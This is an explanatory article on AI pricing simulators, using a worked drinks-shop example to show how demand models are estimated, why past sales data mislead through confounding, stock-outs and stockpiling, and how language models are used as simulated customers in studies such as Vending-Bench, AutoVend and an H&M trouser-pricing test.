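# AI pricing simulators: how they predict the effects of price changes, and what goes wrong when agents optimise against them

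## What a pricing simulator does and who uses it

A pricing simulator is a computer model of a market that predicts the sales, revenue and profit a proposed price would produce. Sellers can use it to test a price before charging it. Its main part is a demand model, which estimates how much customers would buy at each price. Simpler parts track costs, stock and sometimes rival sellers. A graduate student at the MIT Media Lab had built a pricing simulator by 2001, and software companies now sell them to retailers. AI researchers also use simulated markets to train and test pricing agents, which are programs that choose prices by themselves. These agents may follow a fixed rule, learn from results or run on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots).

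### From a price to a profit

Take an invented shop that sells one kind of drink. Each drink costs the shop $2, which is its unit cost. At a price of p dollars, average weekly sales are

Q = 200 − 20p

so every extra dollar on the price loses 20 sales a week, and at $10 nobody buys. The owner does not know this formula. She has her sales records, and they cover only two prices, because the shop has only ever charged $4 or $5. Those prices make up its tested price range, the prices for which it has real sales data.

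Suppose she had a perfect simulator, with the formula above as its demand model, and typed in $4.50. The demand model would predict 200 − 90 = 110 sales. This shop has no rival yet, but in a simulator with a competitor module, a rival might now change its own price, and the demand model would run again with both prices. The simulator then sets sales to demand or stock, whichever is smaller. With at least 110 drinks in the fridge, revenue is $495 and the drinks cost $220, so keeping the price at $4.50 earns $275 a week. A simulator that runs over many weeks carries the leftover stock and cash forward and repeats the calculation.

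| Price | Weekly sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 120 | $480 | $240 |
| $4.50 | 110 | $495 | $275 |
| $5.00 | 100 | $500 | $300 |
| $6.00 | 80 | $480 | $320 |
| $7.00 | 60 | $420 | $300 |

Profit at any price is (p − 2)(200 − 20p), which rearranges to 320 − 20(p − 6)². The squared term is zero at $6 and lowers profit at every other price, so profit is highest there, at $320 a week. That price lies outside the tested range. Revenue, however, peaks at $5, so a simulator set to maximise revenue would recommend staying at the higher of the owner's two usual prices. If the shop could get only 70 drinks a week, the most profitable price would be $6.50, at which demand is exactly 70 and profit is $315, compared with $280 at $6.

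Price elasticity, the usual measure of how strongly customers react, is the percentage change in sales for a one per cent change in price. At $4, a one per cent rise is four cents, which loses 0.8 of a drink out of 120, so the elasticity is about −0.67. At $6 the same calculation gives −1.5. Elasticity differs between the two prices even though the customers and their demand curve are the same, so the shop can't assume that the elasticity at a price it has charged will hold at a price it hasn't.

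Working simulators run the same loop but account for more factors. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had a language-model agent run a simulated vending machine. Such an agent is a program that lets a language model pursue a task by itself, typically by calling software tools repeatedly. Once a day, their simulator calculated each item's sales by multiplying its base sales by a factor that depended on the item's elasticity and how far its price was from a reference price. It then adjusted for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, added random noise, and capped the result at the stock in the machine. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied the base sales, reference price and elasticity. Those values are good enough for testing whether an agent can run a business coherently for months, which was the aim, but they would be a poor basis for pricing real drinks.

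### Forecasts, what-ifs and live tests

A forecast predicts what will happen if the seller carries on as planned, while a what-if prediction (economists call it a counterfactual) predicts what would happen at some other price. A seller can be good at forecasts and still be very bad at what-if predictions. For example, if the drinks shop charges $5 every week and the owner predicts 100 sales, she will be about right every time without learning how many drinks she would sell at $6.

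A much more elaborate vending simulator has the same gap. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) models 20 machines that share a warehouse, using six months of order records from a commercial operator. The researchers tested its demand model on eight weeks of real sales from 67 machines, all later than the records they used to fit it. Simulated total sales came within 0.7% of the real total. For single machines in single weeks, however, the errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's average from the previous four weeks.

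The 0.7% figure is good evidence about volume, but it doesn't show whether a price rise would be profitable, because the check ran every product at its reference price. Shi and colleagues chose the price elasticities themselves and state that the price response is unvalidated. Their elasticities, written without the minus sign, range from 2.4 to 3.5 depending on the type of site, so a 10% price rise cuts a product's attractiveness to customers by 20% to 28%. An agent that experiments with prices in AutoVend is therefore learning what the simulator's designers assumed about how customers respond to price.

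A seller can use past sales to make what-if predictions if it can separate the effect of price from that of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a busy season. Failing to separate them is called confounding. A live price test is more direct. The seller charges real customers randomly assigned prices and measures what they do. But trying a bad price on real customers reduces the seller's profit, while trying it in a simulator does not. For example, a week at $9 would sell 20 drinks and make the shop $140 in profit, compared with $300 at its usual $5.

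Some sellers have had to automate pricing without a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues did this on Tmall, a Chinese online marketplace. Letting the software learn from scratch on real shoppers would have lost money, so they first trained it on logs of prices set by human specialists and older rules. They then scored each candidate policy on logs they had held back, counting a result only where the logged price was close to the one the policy would have picked. After that they moved to field experiments, which began in July 2018 and set real prices for thousands of products. The scoring method is usefully cautious because it gives no credit for a price that nobody had charged, whereas a simulator will return a number for any price.

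### Managers comparing scenarios

The simplest use of a simulator is for a person to compare a few options. Joan Morris built the Learning Curve Simulator for this purpose. *A Simulation-based Approach to Dynamic Pricing* (Morris, 2001) illustrates it with a baseball park that charges one fixed price while ticket touts outside adjust theirs, sometimes from one ticket to the next. The park's manager enters the number of buyers, sellers, seats and days, and how the amount buyers will pay changes as the game approaches. The simulator then creates a population of buyers. Each day they look for a seller whose price they can accept, and those who find one buy and leave. At the end of the day, each seller sets a new price. In Morris's four example trials, an adaptive pricing strategy earned more than the fixed price three times and tied once. Morris noted that a well-chosen fixed price could also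 win, but would usually lose its lead under a different pattern of demand.

*Dynamic Pricing Strategies under a Finite Time Horizon*, a follow-up paper by DiMicco (Morris's later name), Greenwald and Maes, shows how much the results depend on that assumed pattern. It compares two simple pricing agents for a single seller with 1,000 items to sell in 100 days. Goal-Directed adjusted its price to sell out on the last day and no sooner. Derivative-Following repeated yesterday's price change if it had brought in more revenue per item and reversed it if not. With plenty of buyers whose willingness to pay rose over time, Goal-Directed took $168,320 and Derivative-Following took $101,910. When willingness to pay fell instead, Goal-Directed took $148,170 and Derivative-Following took $203,530. Morris recommended running all the patterns because a ballpark can't know in advance which one it will get.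 The agents are scored on revenue rather than profit because one more ticket costs a ballpark almost nothing, but maximising revenue would give the wrong price for a shop that pays $2 for each drink it sells.

Commercial products look much the same to the manager using them. Quicklizard, a pricing-software company, documents a screen that compares four scenarios: keep the current price, accept the system's recommendation (or type in another price), charge the price that maximises profit, or charge the one that maximises revenue. For each scenario, the screen shows predicted units, revenue, profit and margin, with projections of up to 56 weeks. It works only for products that have both a sales forecast and elasticity data. When Pricefx, another vendor, launched a market simulation in 2021, VentureBeat reported that its what-if scenarios also covered rivals' possible counter-moves.

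### Programs that search for the best price

Two of Quicklizard's four scenarios involve more than comparison, since software has to find the profit-maximising and revenue-maximising prices. The optimiser runs the loop for many candidate prices and keeps the best. One drink priced to the cent between $2 and $10 has only 801 candidates, so the optimiser can easily try them all. Ten products with 20 possible prices each have about ten trillion combinations, so it needs a search method that doesn't try every one.

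Choosing the best price also requires an objective. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) uses a pair of H&M trousers as an example. For each price, its simulator returns a range of possible sales with probabilities, rather than a single number. A seller can then maximise average revenue across all outcomes, or average revenue across the worst 25% of outcomes, which suits a seller who fears a bad season more than they value a good one. The two objectives can lead to different prices.

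A manager who looks at four scenarios will probably notice an odd one, but an optimiser picks whichever has the highest predicted profit. Quicklizard warns in its documentation that its two optimising prices come straight from the demand curve without limits, can be relatively high, and are illustrations rather than recommendations.

### Agents that use a simulator, or learn inside one

AI agents use simulators in two ways. An agent can call a simulator as a tool, much as the manager does. It proposes $6, reads the predicted profit, tries $6.50, and then recommends a price. An agent can also operate inside a simulator, as in AutoVend, where it can't test a price before setting it. It sets its prices, ends the day, and sees what sold, while the demand parameters stay hidden. Shi and colleagues ran five language-model agents this way for 180 simulated days, and four of them finished behind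 a rule-based stock-control program.

Developers can also train agents inside a simulator, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries an action, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards actions that scored well. In pricing, the score is normally revenue or profit. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (2025) describes a typical setup. Each simulated week, the agents submit prices, a demand model fitted in advance predicts sales, the simulator computes revenue, and the agents choose again. Language models can also be trained this way. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a language-model seller practised on simulated buyers that did not learn, and it captured a growing share of the gains from trade during training.

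Trial and error takes many trials, which is the main reason to do it in simulation. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that standard learning algorithms with feedback only on their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle at competitive prices in a simulated market. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than eleven years. Language-model agents adapted much faster.

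Products meant for real stores may not use a simulator at all. Anthropic released an open-source blueprint for shop software on 1 September 2026, according to noze's *Anthropic releases commerce-agents*. It includes a merchant agent, which supports the people who run a store. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* describes price and promotion recommendations based on the store's own sales history. The technical guide, Anthropic's *Commerce agent*, adds that each recommendation comes with a margin preview and is held as a staged change. Software checks the change against limits such as a maximum price move, and it takes effect only after a person approves it outside the chat. But calculating a margin requires only a price and a unit cost. At $6, the drinks shop would see a margin of $4 per drink, but it would need a demand model to predict that it would sell 80 drinks. The guide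 doesn't list a demand model among the agent's parts, though a store could supply one through the analytics and pricing systems that the agent connects to.

### How common they are

The best recent figures are for algorithmic pricing, which only partly overlaps with simulator use. In *This time it's personal*, Lombardelli and Patel (2026) report a Bank of England survey that, over the three months to January 2026, asked more than 1,600 UK firms about pricing. Among firms in consumer-facing sectors, 21% used algorithms to adjust prices in response to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and the share was expected to reach 31% within a year. Some of those algorithms may only track a rival's price, which doesn't require a demand model. A firm whose manager consults a simulator but sets prices by hand would not be counted in the 21%.

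AsiaOne's *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026) cites a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which found that companies offering tools to tailor prices and promotions had at least 250 clients. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, a retail technology company, said that grocery and general merchandise retailers very rarely change prices through the day, and that retailers with electronic labels typically update them on a schedule, often weekly. A weekly schedule leaves time for someone to check a simulator's prediction before the new price reaches the shelf.

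## Estimating how sales respond to price

The drinks shop's true demand line, Q = 200 − 20p, describes an average week. The owner has to estimate that line from her sales records, but those records are misleading because she took demand into account when she set her prices.

### Why past sales mislead

Suppose half the shop's weeks are quiet and half are busy. At any given price, it sells 4 fewer drinks than average in a quiet week and 4 more in a busy one. The owner charges $4 when she expects a quiet week and $5 when she expects a busy one, so her records show 120 − 4 = 116 sales at $4 and 100 + 4 = 104 sales at $5. The line through those two points is

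Q = 164 − 12p

which makes it look as if an extra dollar loses 12 sales. It really loses 20, but the busy weeks add 8 back. At $6 the fitted line predicts 92 sales, while an average week would bring 80. Software that maximised profit on this line would set too high a price.

The size of the error follows from a formula. When a seller fits a straight line by least squares,

fitted slope = true slope + Cov(price, hidden demand) / Var(price)

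where hidden demand is whatever moves sales apart from price and does not appear in the model. In the shop, price is 50 cents above or below its average in the same weeks that hidden demand is 4 drinks above or below. The covariance is 0.5 × 4 = 2, the variance is 0.5² = 0.25, and the error is 2 / 0.25 = 8. The number of weeks isn't in the formula, so ten more years of records would give the owner the same −12.

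The error can also go the other way. If the shop charged $4 in busy weeks and $5 in quiet ones, it would sell 124 and 96 drinks, and the fitted slope would be −28. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) derives the formula for this second case, in which a retailer discounts more deeply when it expects strong demand. Sometimes the price depends on the quantity ordered. The giftware records used for the demand model in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* include volume discounts of more than 50%, so some prices are low because the orders were large.

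Comparing quiet weeks only with other quiet weeks doesn't solve this, because every quiet week in the shop's records has a price of $4. The owner needs price changes that were made for reasons unrelated to demand.

### Random prices

If she tossed a coin each Monday to choose between $4 and $5, about half the weeks at each price would be busy. Over enough weeks, average sales would approach 120 at $4 and 100 at $5, giving a slope of −20 even if she didn't know which weeks were busy.

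This works only if a price change in one place doesn't affect sales elsewhere, which often isn't true when a seller randomises prices across products. Say the shop sells 50 each of two flavours a week at $5, then raises one to $6. Twenty of that flavour's buyers switch to the other. The $6 flavour now makes a profit of 30 × $4 = $120 and the $5 flavour makes 70 × $3 = $210, so $6 looks much worse than $5. But ten of those who switched would have paid $6 if both flavours had cost that much. With both at $6, the shop would sell 40 of each and make $160 per flavour, up from $150 with both at $5.

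Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) proved in *Price Experimentation and Interference* that interference can make the usual comparison of test and control products get the sign of the profit effect wrong. They then calibrated their model to published estimates for Airbnb, the home-rental site, and found that this error was possible in every city market covered. Direct evidence is weaker. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) estimated that interference accounted for 37% of the measured effect of a pricing change on nights booked, but the estimate was not statistically significant. A seller can reduce the problem by randomising whole regions or weeks, but then has fewer units to compare.

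### Cost shocks and other instruments

A seller that can't randomise can look for something that moved its price for reasons unrelated to demand. Economists call this an instrumental variable, or instrument. Suppose the shop's supplier adds a delivery surcharge in some weeks, equally often in quiet and busy ones, and the owner then adds 50 cents to whatever she would have charged. The average price is $4.50 without the surcharge and $5.00 with it, and average sales are 110 and 100. Dividing the change in sales by the change in price gives −10 / 0.50 = −20, which is the true slope. Writing z for the instrument, the general formula is

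slope = Cov(z, sales) / Cov(z, price)

The instrument must move the price, have no connection with hidden demand, and affect sales only through the price. The owner can check the first condition in her records, but she has to assume the other two. The second fails if the supplier adds the surcharge in heatwaves, when it is short of vans, because people also want more drinks then. The third fails if the supplier charges every shop on the street, because rivals' prices rise too and some of their customers come to her.

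Airbnb uses an instrument because hosts, not the company, set the prices. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces* (Wu and Schmierer, 2026) uses the fact that the supply of listings relative to demand grew faster in some destinations than in others. In one destination, it grew by more than 60% and the average price fell 13%, while in another, it grew much less and the price rose 4%. Wu and Schmierer acknowledge that nobody can prove that such an instrument affects bookings only through price. They therefore compared their estimates with pricing experiments, found that the estimates slightly overstated how sensitive guests were to price, and scaled them down. A later experiment closely matched the updated estimates.

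### Double machine learning

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) set out a method for sellers with detailed records. In its simplest form, it assumes that

Q = βp + g(x) + error

where β is the price effect, x is everything the seller recorded about the week, and g is an unknown and possibly very complicated function. One machine-learning model predicts the price from x, and another predicts sales from x. The seller subtracts both predictions from the actual figures and fits a line through what remains:

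β = Σ(p − p̂)(Q − Q̂) / Σ(p − p̂)²

Here p̂ and Q̂ are the two predictions. Each model predicts only weeks it was not trained on, which stops overfitting from distorting the estimate.

This method wouldn't work on the shop's usual records, because the season predicts the price perfectly and leaves no price variation to learn from. But suppose the owner forgets to lower the price in one quiet week out of ten, and sells 96 drinks at $5 that week. The best predictions for a quiet week are then a price of $4.10 and sales of 114 drinks. In the week she forgot, the price was 90 cents above its prediction and sales were 18 drinks below the predicted number. In each of the other nine, the price was 10 cents below its prediction and sales were 2 drinks above. Both differences give a slope of −20 drinks per dollar.

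The method needs x to include every influence on demand that also affected the price. If the owner had kept the price at $5 because she expected a coach party, but hadn't recorded it, the leftover price would still be related to the coach party's demand. *Estimation and Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in High-Dimensional Dynamic Panels* (2017) argues that a firm analysing its own sales can meet this condition because it has the demand signals it used to set its prices. That is believable if software set every price from stored inputs, but less so if managers could overrule it. *Long Story Short* (2021) offers a partial safeguard by showing how to calculate the strength an unrecorded influence would need to move an estimated price elasticity to a given value.

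*Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, that combines double machine learning with a neural-network forecaster. The model beat ordinary forecasting models when the pricing policy changed and did slightly worse when it stayed the same. This makes sense because the old link between price and hidden demand improves forecasts as long as the seller keeps pricing the same way.

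### Choosing a demand curve

To predict sales at prices the seller has never charged, the simulator needs a formula relating sales, Q, to price, p. In a linear model, Q = a − bp, each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by the same number of units. In a constant-elasticity model, Q = Ap^η, each 1% increase in price reduces sales by the same percentage. Taking logarithms gives log Q = log A + η log p, which a seller can fit as a straight line.

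The logit model starts from individual customers. Each one chooses the option with the highest utility, which for product j is δ_j plus a random personal taste, where

δ_j = x_jβ − αp_j + ξ_j

In this formula x_j describes the product, α is sensitivity to price, and ξ_j is appeal that the seller's data don't record. Under a standard assumption about the random tastes, the share of customers who choose product j is

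s_j = exp(δ_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(δ_k))

and the 1 stands for buying nothing. The elasticity is −αp_j(1 − s_j), so it changes with the price.

Suppose the owner chose between two prices by coin toss and found that she sells 120 drinks a week at $4 and 100 at $5. All three models can fit both points exactly, if the logit model assumes 200 potential customers a week.

| Price | Linear (the truth) | Constant elasticity | Logit |
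|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| $5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $6 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| $7 | 60 | 76 | 62 |
| $9 | 20 | 62 | 33 |

The data give no reason to prefer one column over another, but the constant-elasticity model predicts three times the true sales at $9. Its elasticity is about −0.82 at every price, so predicted profit keeps rising with price and the model has no best price.

*Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (Iyer, 2026) measured this kind of error in simulated stores. Models trained on price cuts of up to 40% were tested on predicting the effect of a 60% cut. Where the gain from deeper cuts levelled off, a constant-elasticity model predicted 16.8 times the true gain. Giving the model a curve that could flatten reduced its typical error from a factor of about 2.1 to about 1.2 across eight kinds of untried plan.

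### Which products customers switch to

A seller with many products also needs cross-price elasticities, which describe how one product's price affects another's sales. A constant-elasticity model needs a separate one for every ordered pair of products, or 9,900 for 100 products. Most sellers have too little data to estimate that many. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes how PepsiCo's pricing system builds each product's own-price elasticity from components shared across brands, package sizes, flavours and retailers.

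Plain logit needs only one price coefficient, but it predicts unrealistic switching between products. The ratio of two products' shares is exp(δ_j − δ_k), which doesn't depend on the price of any third product. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 200 people visit a larger version of the shop, where 100 buy its original cola, 40 buy a second cola, 40 buy orange juice and 20 buy nothing. The original cola's price then rises and 20 of its buyers give it up. To keep the other ratios fixed, plain logit divides these 20 people in proportion to the remaining shares, so it predicts that 8 will switch to the second cola, 8 will switch to orange juice and 4 will buy nothing. Most people who give up one cola would surely be more likely to choose another cola than orange juice.

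Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes published the best-known solution in 1995, using the car market. In their random-coefficients logit, α and β vary between customers, and a product's share is an average over all of them:

s_j = average over customers i of exp(x_jβ_i − α_i p_j + ξ_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(x_kβ_i − α_i p_k + ξ_k))

Say 120 of the 200 visitors are cola lovers, of whom 80 buy the original cola, 32 the second cola, 4 juice and 4 nothing. Among the other 80 visitors, the numbers are 20, 8, 36 and 16, in the same order. The totals are the same as before, and each group still follows plain logit. But most of the 20 lost buyers are cola lovers. If both groups are equally sensitive to price, about 12 of the 20 switch to the second cola, 5 switch to juice and 3 buy nothing.

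To fit the model, the economist guesses how tastes vary, finds the ξ values that make the predicted shares match the real ones, and adjusts the guess until those values are unrelated to the instruments. The instruments are still necessary because sellers tend to charge more for products with high unrecorded appeal. Random coefficients make the predicted switching more realistic, but they don't correct this confounding. A seller can also learn about switching directly by removing products at random and seeing what customers buy instead. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) develops this approach.

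The richer model doesn't always change the estimate much. For one set of 20 products, *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) reports an average own-price elasticity of −0.49 with plain logit and −0.53 with a Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes-type model. Fitting both to only 107 of the original 234 weeks changed the estimates to −1.53 and −1.48, so the choice of weeks mattered far more than the choice of model.

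A wrong choice model can reduce revenue. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, Shen and Jaillet (2026) gave a hotel-pricing agent a logit model to predict cancellations and changes to bookings. When the simulated customers didn't behave as logit assumes, the agent earned 1.4% to 2.6% less revenue than a similar agent without the model. When customers fitted the model but conditions such as the level of demand shifted, the agent with the model did significantly better in 5 of 10 scenarios, by up to 12.4%.

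### What boosted trees and neural networks add

Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. Both boosted trees and neural networks can pick up patterns that nobody wrote into a formula, such as a discount that works better at weekends. Zalando uses LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program, to forecast demand for more than 5 million products, and uses those forecasts to set prices for its sales campaigns. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) found in live tests that the system earned about 6% more profit than the company's earlier mix of algorithms and manual pricing.

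Trees are especially weak at prices outside the range already tried, because their predictions stay constant there. If the shop's owner fitted one to her sales at $4 and $5, it would predict the same sales at $6, $9 and $90 as at $5. In Iyer's simulated stores, LightGBM predicted only a tenth of the true gain from a 60% price cut.

Flexible models are still vulnerable to confounding, since they can fit a misleading pattern as well as a true one. Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, where they knew the true effect of changing a price by 10%. When prices followed hidden demand, LightGBM's error in the price effect was 9.2%, compared with 4.6% for double machine learning with valid instruments. Without confounding, the errors were 6.6% and 4.8%. Under confounding, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the price effects estimated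 without instruments.

Adding the instruments to LightGBM's inputs raised its error to 15.3%, worse than the 14.4% error from predicting that price had no effect. This happened because once a model has accounted for the price changes that the instruments explain, hidden demand drives more of the remaining price variation. Regressing price on the instruments and giving LightGBM the residual, which stands in for hidden demand, lowered the error to 6.4%.

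On real sales records, Hong and colleagues could check only the direction of the predicted effect. LightGBM predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise for 92% of the cracker records and 84% of the cereal records. Double machine learning did so for all of them, although its forecasts were less accurate. Developers can build the right direction into a model, as *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (2026) does with a neural network in which a higher price always lowers predicted sales. This rules out predictions that sales rise with price, but the estimated size of the effect can still be wrong, as it was for the drinks shop, whose mistaken line also slopes downwards.

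Agreement between models is weak evidence that their estimates are right. In *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026), Iyer simulated merchants who scheduled promotions for weeks of high demand. LightGBM overstated the extra sales from price cuts and promotions by a factor of 1.26, and a neural model overstated them by a factor of 1.33 to 1.40. The two models largely agreed because both had learned from the same misleading data. The neural model's forecasts were also more accurate in this market than in one with randomly timed promotions.

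### Stock-outs and stockpiling

Setting prices at random doesn't correct for stockouts, which make recorded sales lower than demand. Suppose the shop's fridge holds 110 drinks for the week. At $4 customers want 120, but the till records only 110. At $5 they want 100, and the till records all 100. Sales appear to fall by 10 drinks when the price rises by $1, but demand falls by 20. Dropping the weeks when the fridge was empty would create a new bias, because those are the weeks of highest demand. It is better to treat the 110 as a minimum and estimate how much more customers would have bought. A simulator then has to apply the stock limit again when it predicts sales, as Zalando's system does.

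Weeks with no sales cause a similar problem. Logit never predicts a share of exactly zero, so analysts often drop those weeks. Wu and Schmierer warn that this can cause large biases. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* cites earlier work in which the average elasticity was −0.57 without the zeros and −1.51 with a method that included them.

Stockpiling makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Suppose that in each $4 week, ten customers buy a second drink for the following week, when the price will be $5. The shop sells 130 drinks at $4 and 90 at $5, which suggests a slope of −40, but a permanent move from $4 to $5 would lose only 20 sales a week. Hendel and Nevo's *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* uses two years of household purchases to estimate that ignoring stockpiling overstates own-price elasticities by 30% and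 understates how much products take sales from one another.

A simulator therefore has to distinguish temporary price changes from lasting ones. Iyer's audit set the true elasticity at −2.5 for temporary cuts and −0.5 for lasting changes. The neural model predicted much the same response to both, overstating the response to lasting changes by a factor of 4.7 to 6.5. LightGBM, whose inputs included each product's recent prices, came much closer, with an elasticity of −0.64 to −0.70 for lasting changes.

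### Checking the estimates against a supermarket experiment

Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, tested many of these methods at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Over 35 weeks from July 2019, the chain charged 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 test stores, while another 34 stores priced as usual. Most weekly price changes in the test stores were within 20%. The researchers estimated a constant elasticity for each product and averaged the results.

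| Stores | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 34 control stores | −1.63 | −1.97 |
| 82 test stores | −2.05 | −0.34 (random prices) |

An elasticity of −1.97 means that a 10% price rise loses about 17% of sales, while −0.34 means it loses about 3%. Controlling for promotions moved the control stores' estimate to −1.08 and the test stores' to −0.32, which closed only part of the gap. A gap also remained after allowing for stockpiling, and after using last week's price or the chain's prices elsewhere as instruments. Cost shocks were mostly too weak to use as instruments, since wholesale prices had a reasonably strong positive link with shelf prices for only 35 of the 409 products. Bray and colleagues suggest that stores cut prices when demand was about to surge, or moved discounted products to better shelves without recording it, but they call these explanations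 speculative.

Two reviewers questioned the result in the Unjournal's 2026 evaluations of the study, which appeared under its new, softer title, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. Lars Roemheld calculated that with an elasticity of −0.34, a 20% price rise would increase revenue by about 12% and lift a typical grocer's net margin from 2–3% to 13–15%. It would be odd for a grocer to forgo that much profit. He suggested that shoppers may not have noticed price changes that came without a promotional sign, or that stock-outs hid the extra demand at low prices. The other reviewer thought a constant-elasticity formula was too rigid, because the experiment measured demand at prices different from those the stores normally charged.

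Bray and colleagues have partial answers. Cheap groceries can bring people in to buy other things, so a store may reasonably price a product below the level that would earn the most from that product alone. They also found similar results for prices above and below the old level, and for prices that stayed nearly steady for months, so a rigid formula or slow reactions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Roemheld may still be right that −0.34 is too close to zero, but a simulator fitted to this chain's ordinary records would probably have overestimated the sales lost to an unadvertised price rise.

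Studies of household and business electricity use show the same pattern. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) pools 1,601 short-run estimates from 220 studies. The average elasticity was −0.365 in studies that made no serious attempt to deal with confounding, −0.304 in those that used instruments, and −0.091 in experiments and natural experiments. Only eight studies are in the last group, but the difference between it and the first remained after adjusting for other features of the studies. The drinks shop's records have the opposite bias, making customers look less sensitive to price than they are. A seller therefore can't correct for the bias without knowing how it set its past prices.

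## Using language models as simulated customers

A seller launching a new product has no sales records to fit a demand curve to. Simulators such as Virtual Taobao, which learn customers' behaviour from click logs, have the same problem. A language model, however, will give an answer about any product that someone can describe. Vending-Bench uses this ability crudely, by accepting whatever elasticity GPT-4o supplied for each item. A more careful approach is to have the model answer in the role of many different customers, then correct its answers using real sales.

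### From customer profiles to a demand curve

In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Chengpiao Huang and Kaizheng Wang sort a retailer's past customers into groups by age, how often they buy, what they usually pay and what they mostly buy. They turn each group into a profile. They then give a language model the profile, a product's description and photo, and a list of prices, and ask how likely a customer with that profile would be to buy at each price.

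One of their example prompts describes an H&M customer aged 25 to 34 who makes one to six purchases a month, mostly trousers, and typically pays between $18.98 and $22.93. For a pair of light blue skinny jeans, GPT-5-mini returned a probability of 0.95 at $11.99, falling to 0.64 at $19.99. Those numbers are far too high, since most people who look at a pair of jeans online don't buy it. But the model may still be right about which customers, products and prices make a purchase more likely. Huang and Wang therefore rescale all the answers with one formula:

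log(q′ / (1 − q′)) = a + b × log(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the model's answer and q′ is the rescaled probability. The fraction q / (1 − q) is the odds of buying, so the rescaling works on the logarithm of the odds. Changing a moves every probability up or down, and changing b stretches or shrinks the differences between them. Because b must be positive, the rescaling keeps the answers in the same order.

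The simulator then averages over the K profiles:

s(p) = α₁q′₁(p) + α₂q′₂(p) + … + α_K q′_K(p)

where s(p) is the share of people who buy at price p and each α is the weight of one profile. The weights add up to less than 1 if some people would not buy at any price. If N people see the product and decide independently, the probability of exactly d sales is

P(d) = C(N, d) × s^d × (1 − s)^(N − d)

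where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d buyers from N people. This is the binomial distribution, and it gives the simulator a range of possible sales at each price.

Software chooses a, b, N and the weights to make the retailer's past sales as probable as possible. For example, if the model's answers for students fall steeply as price rises and its answers for office workers hardly fall, a steep drop in past sales at higher prices will give students more weight. H&M's records leave out days on which a product sold nothing, so the recorded days are not typical. Huang and Wang correct for this by dividing P(d) by 1 − (1 − s)^N, the probability of at least one sale.

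### What rescaling can and can't correct

Suppose 200 people a week consider buying from the drinks shop, and one profile describes them all. The owner has set prices by coin toss, so she knows that she sells 120 drinks a week at $4 and 100 at $5. The language model gives purchase probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, which would mean 180 and 160 sales. With b = 0.5 and a = −0.69, the formula takes the square root of the odds and then halves it, which lowers the predictions to 120 and 100 sales, matching her records.

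| Price | Model's answer | Odds | Rescaled odds | Rescaled probability | Predicted sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 120 |
| $5 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100 |
| $6, if the answer is 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.78 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 80 |
| $6, if the answer is 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 93 |

The true figure at $6 is 80. The simulator would be exactly right if the model happened to answer 0.64, but it would overstate weekly profit by about $50 if the model answered 0.75. The owner can't use her records to decide which answer to trust, because both versions of the simulator fit them perfectly. With two prices and two adjustable numbers, she could fit the simulator to her records using any pair of answers that falls as the price rises.

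Rescaling also reproduces any confounding in the sales data it is fitted to. If the owner used her sales from before the coin tosses, the simulator would underestimate how sensitive customers are to price, as the straight line did.

### What the H&M test measured

Huang and Wang tested the method on 100 popular H&M trouser products sold online in the year to September 2019, each of which had sold at five or more prices. They used 50 profiles and GPT-5-mini. In each of ten random splits, they fitted the simulator to 60 products and predicted daily sales of the other 40.

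Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares a predicted distribution with the sales that actually occurred:

CRPS = E|X − z| − ½ E|X − X′|

where z is actual sales, X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction, and E means the average. Lower is better. If the prediction is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the ordinary absolute error.

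| Model | CRPS | Average error in mean sales |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, calibrated | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| Language model, uncalibrated | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Embedding model with profiles | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| Embedding model without profiles | 1.19 | 1.46 |

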